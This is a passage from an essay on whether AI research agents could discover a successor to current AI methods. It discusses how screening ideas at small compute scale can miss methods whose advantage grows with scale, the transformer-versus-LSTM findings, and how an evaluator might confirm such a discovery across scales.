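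As with repeated attempts at a maths problem, the difficulty is finding the right answer among the wrong ones. Suppose a laboratory uses small experiments to screen a thousand proposals, only one of which is good. If the screen passes the good one and 5% of the bad ones, the laboratory has about 51 candidates and will need to run 26 large tests, on average, to find the good one. AI can make the proposals and the screening almost free, but the laboratory still has to pay for the large tests.

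A good idea may also fail the screen. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

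They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early transformers. Adopting the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. With the remaining improvements, the total comes to 3,360. Because these factors multiply, the team measured shares on a logarithmic scale:

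log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%.

About 88% of the gain the researchers could explain came from two changes that help mainly at large scale. They conclude that limited compute could make such changes harder to discover as well as to use, and that some useful methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests.

A hypothetical method might be half as efficient as the current one at 10¹⁸ operations, but double its relative efficiency with every tenfold increase in compute. It would match the current method at 10¹⁹ operations and be eight times as efficient at 10²². A laboratory that screens ideas at 10¹⁸ operations would reject it. Screening at 10²⁰ would reveal its advantage, but each test would use a hundred times as much compute, so the same compute budget would cover a hundredth as many ideas.

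The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied would handle such a method badly, because they abandoned ambitious ideas after one weak result on a small dataset. More compute alone wouldn't fix this. They would also have to learn when a failure at small scale is uninformative.

The 88% is uncertain. The team's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from far smaller models. The experiments also left out everything since 2023, including reasoning models, and improvements in training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress in their own small models.

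The same experiments partly support the optimists. Even in tiny models, transformers were better than LSTMs and the difference in slope was visible. A laboratory could have AI systems train each new design at several small sizes and look for a steeper slope instead of a better score at one size. This would identify the hypothetical method above, as long as its slope stayed steady.

But slopes from small models can mislead. Before Chinchilla, an influential 2020 study recommended putting too much of a growing compute budget into larger models and too little into more data. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the study's use of small models. AI can make such measurements cheaper and more careful, but only a large run can confirm that the trend holds at scale.

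### Whether AI systems search too close to what they know

Another objection is that systems trained on current methods will mostly propose variations on them. Sol's borrowed technique fits this. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, also reports that most agents on AI4AI-Bench, a test of AI research, still did not change the core learning algorithm.

Steven Byrnes argues that a model with fixed parameters can't imitate the years of learning behind a new field. If he is right, a million copies of the model would thoroughly explore ideas close to known ones but go no further. A laboratory that kept training its models on the results of their own research might avoid this limit.

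Human researchers also stay close to what they know. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the experts, and the highest mark either agent received was for originality, 3 out of 4 for the paper on personas. An agent also has no career to protect, so a laboratory can tell it to spend a month on an unfashionable idea. But laboratories may not do that. If they mostly ask for higher benchmark scores, cheap AI labour will concentrate research even more on the current approach.

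AI could also help without coming up with the idea itself. Agents are already good at building and testing designs, so a person with an unusual one can now try it in much less time. This is the most plausible way for current systems to bring a new paradigm closer, and it helps small groups most, since they have few engineers. But by the calculation above, the gain for any one idea is modest until somebody provides the chips for a large test.

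### What would count as success

The clearest sign that AI can find a successor to inference-time compute would be a method that an AI system devised, that beats the best human-designed methods, and that keeps its advantage at larger scale. Each of these three conditions needs a separate check.

To establish that the AI devised the method, an evaluator would search for earlier versions in the literature and in the material the model could access, as Epoch AI did with Sol and Astra. The evaluator should also record any human hints. For a fair comparison, the human method needs as much tuning as the new one, and both need fresh training runs so that nobody can select lucky results from earlier runs.

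The comparison should then cover several scales. An evaluator might measure the compute saved at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, publish a prediction for 10²³, and then test it. If the savings fell from 3 times to 2 and then 1.3, that would suggest the method would soon stop helping. A steady twofold saving would be a valuable improvement to the current recipe. Savings that grew from 1.2 times to 2 and then 3.3 would look much more like the transformer's advantage over LSTMs. If the final test confirmed that growth, it would be strong evidence that AI can find the kind of change that has mattered most.

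A new paradigm might also let a model do something that current models can't, such as retain what it learns from one job to the next, without saving any compute on existing tasks. The evaluator would then have to compare the new model with a current one that has a much larger inference budget and good notes from earlier jobs.

Some AI research has already passed the easier parts of this test. Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, in which agents beat the human baseline at training models on the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This shows that AI can improve on human work when every attempt gets a quick, reliable score, but not whether the improvements hold at larger scale. Leading laboratories can run larger tests, but they have commercial reasons to keep a successful method secret, so outsiders might not learn of the first real success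 until much later.
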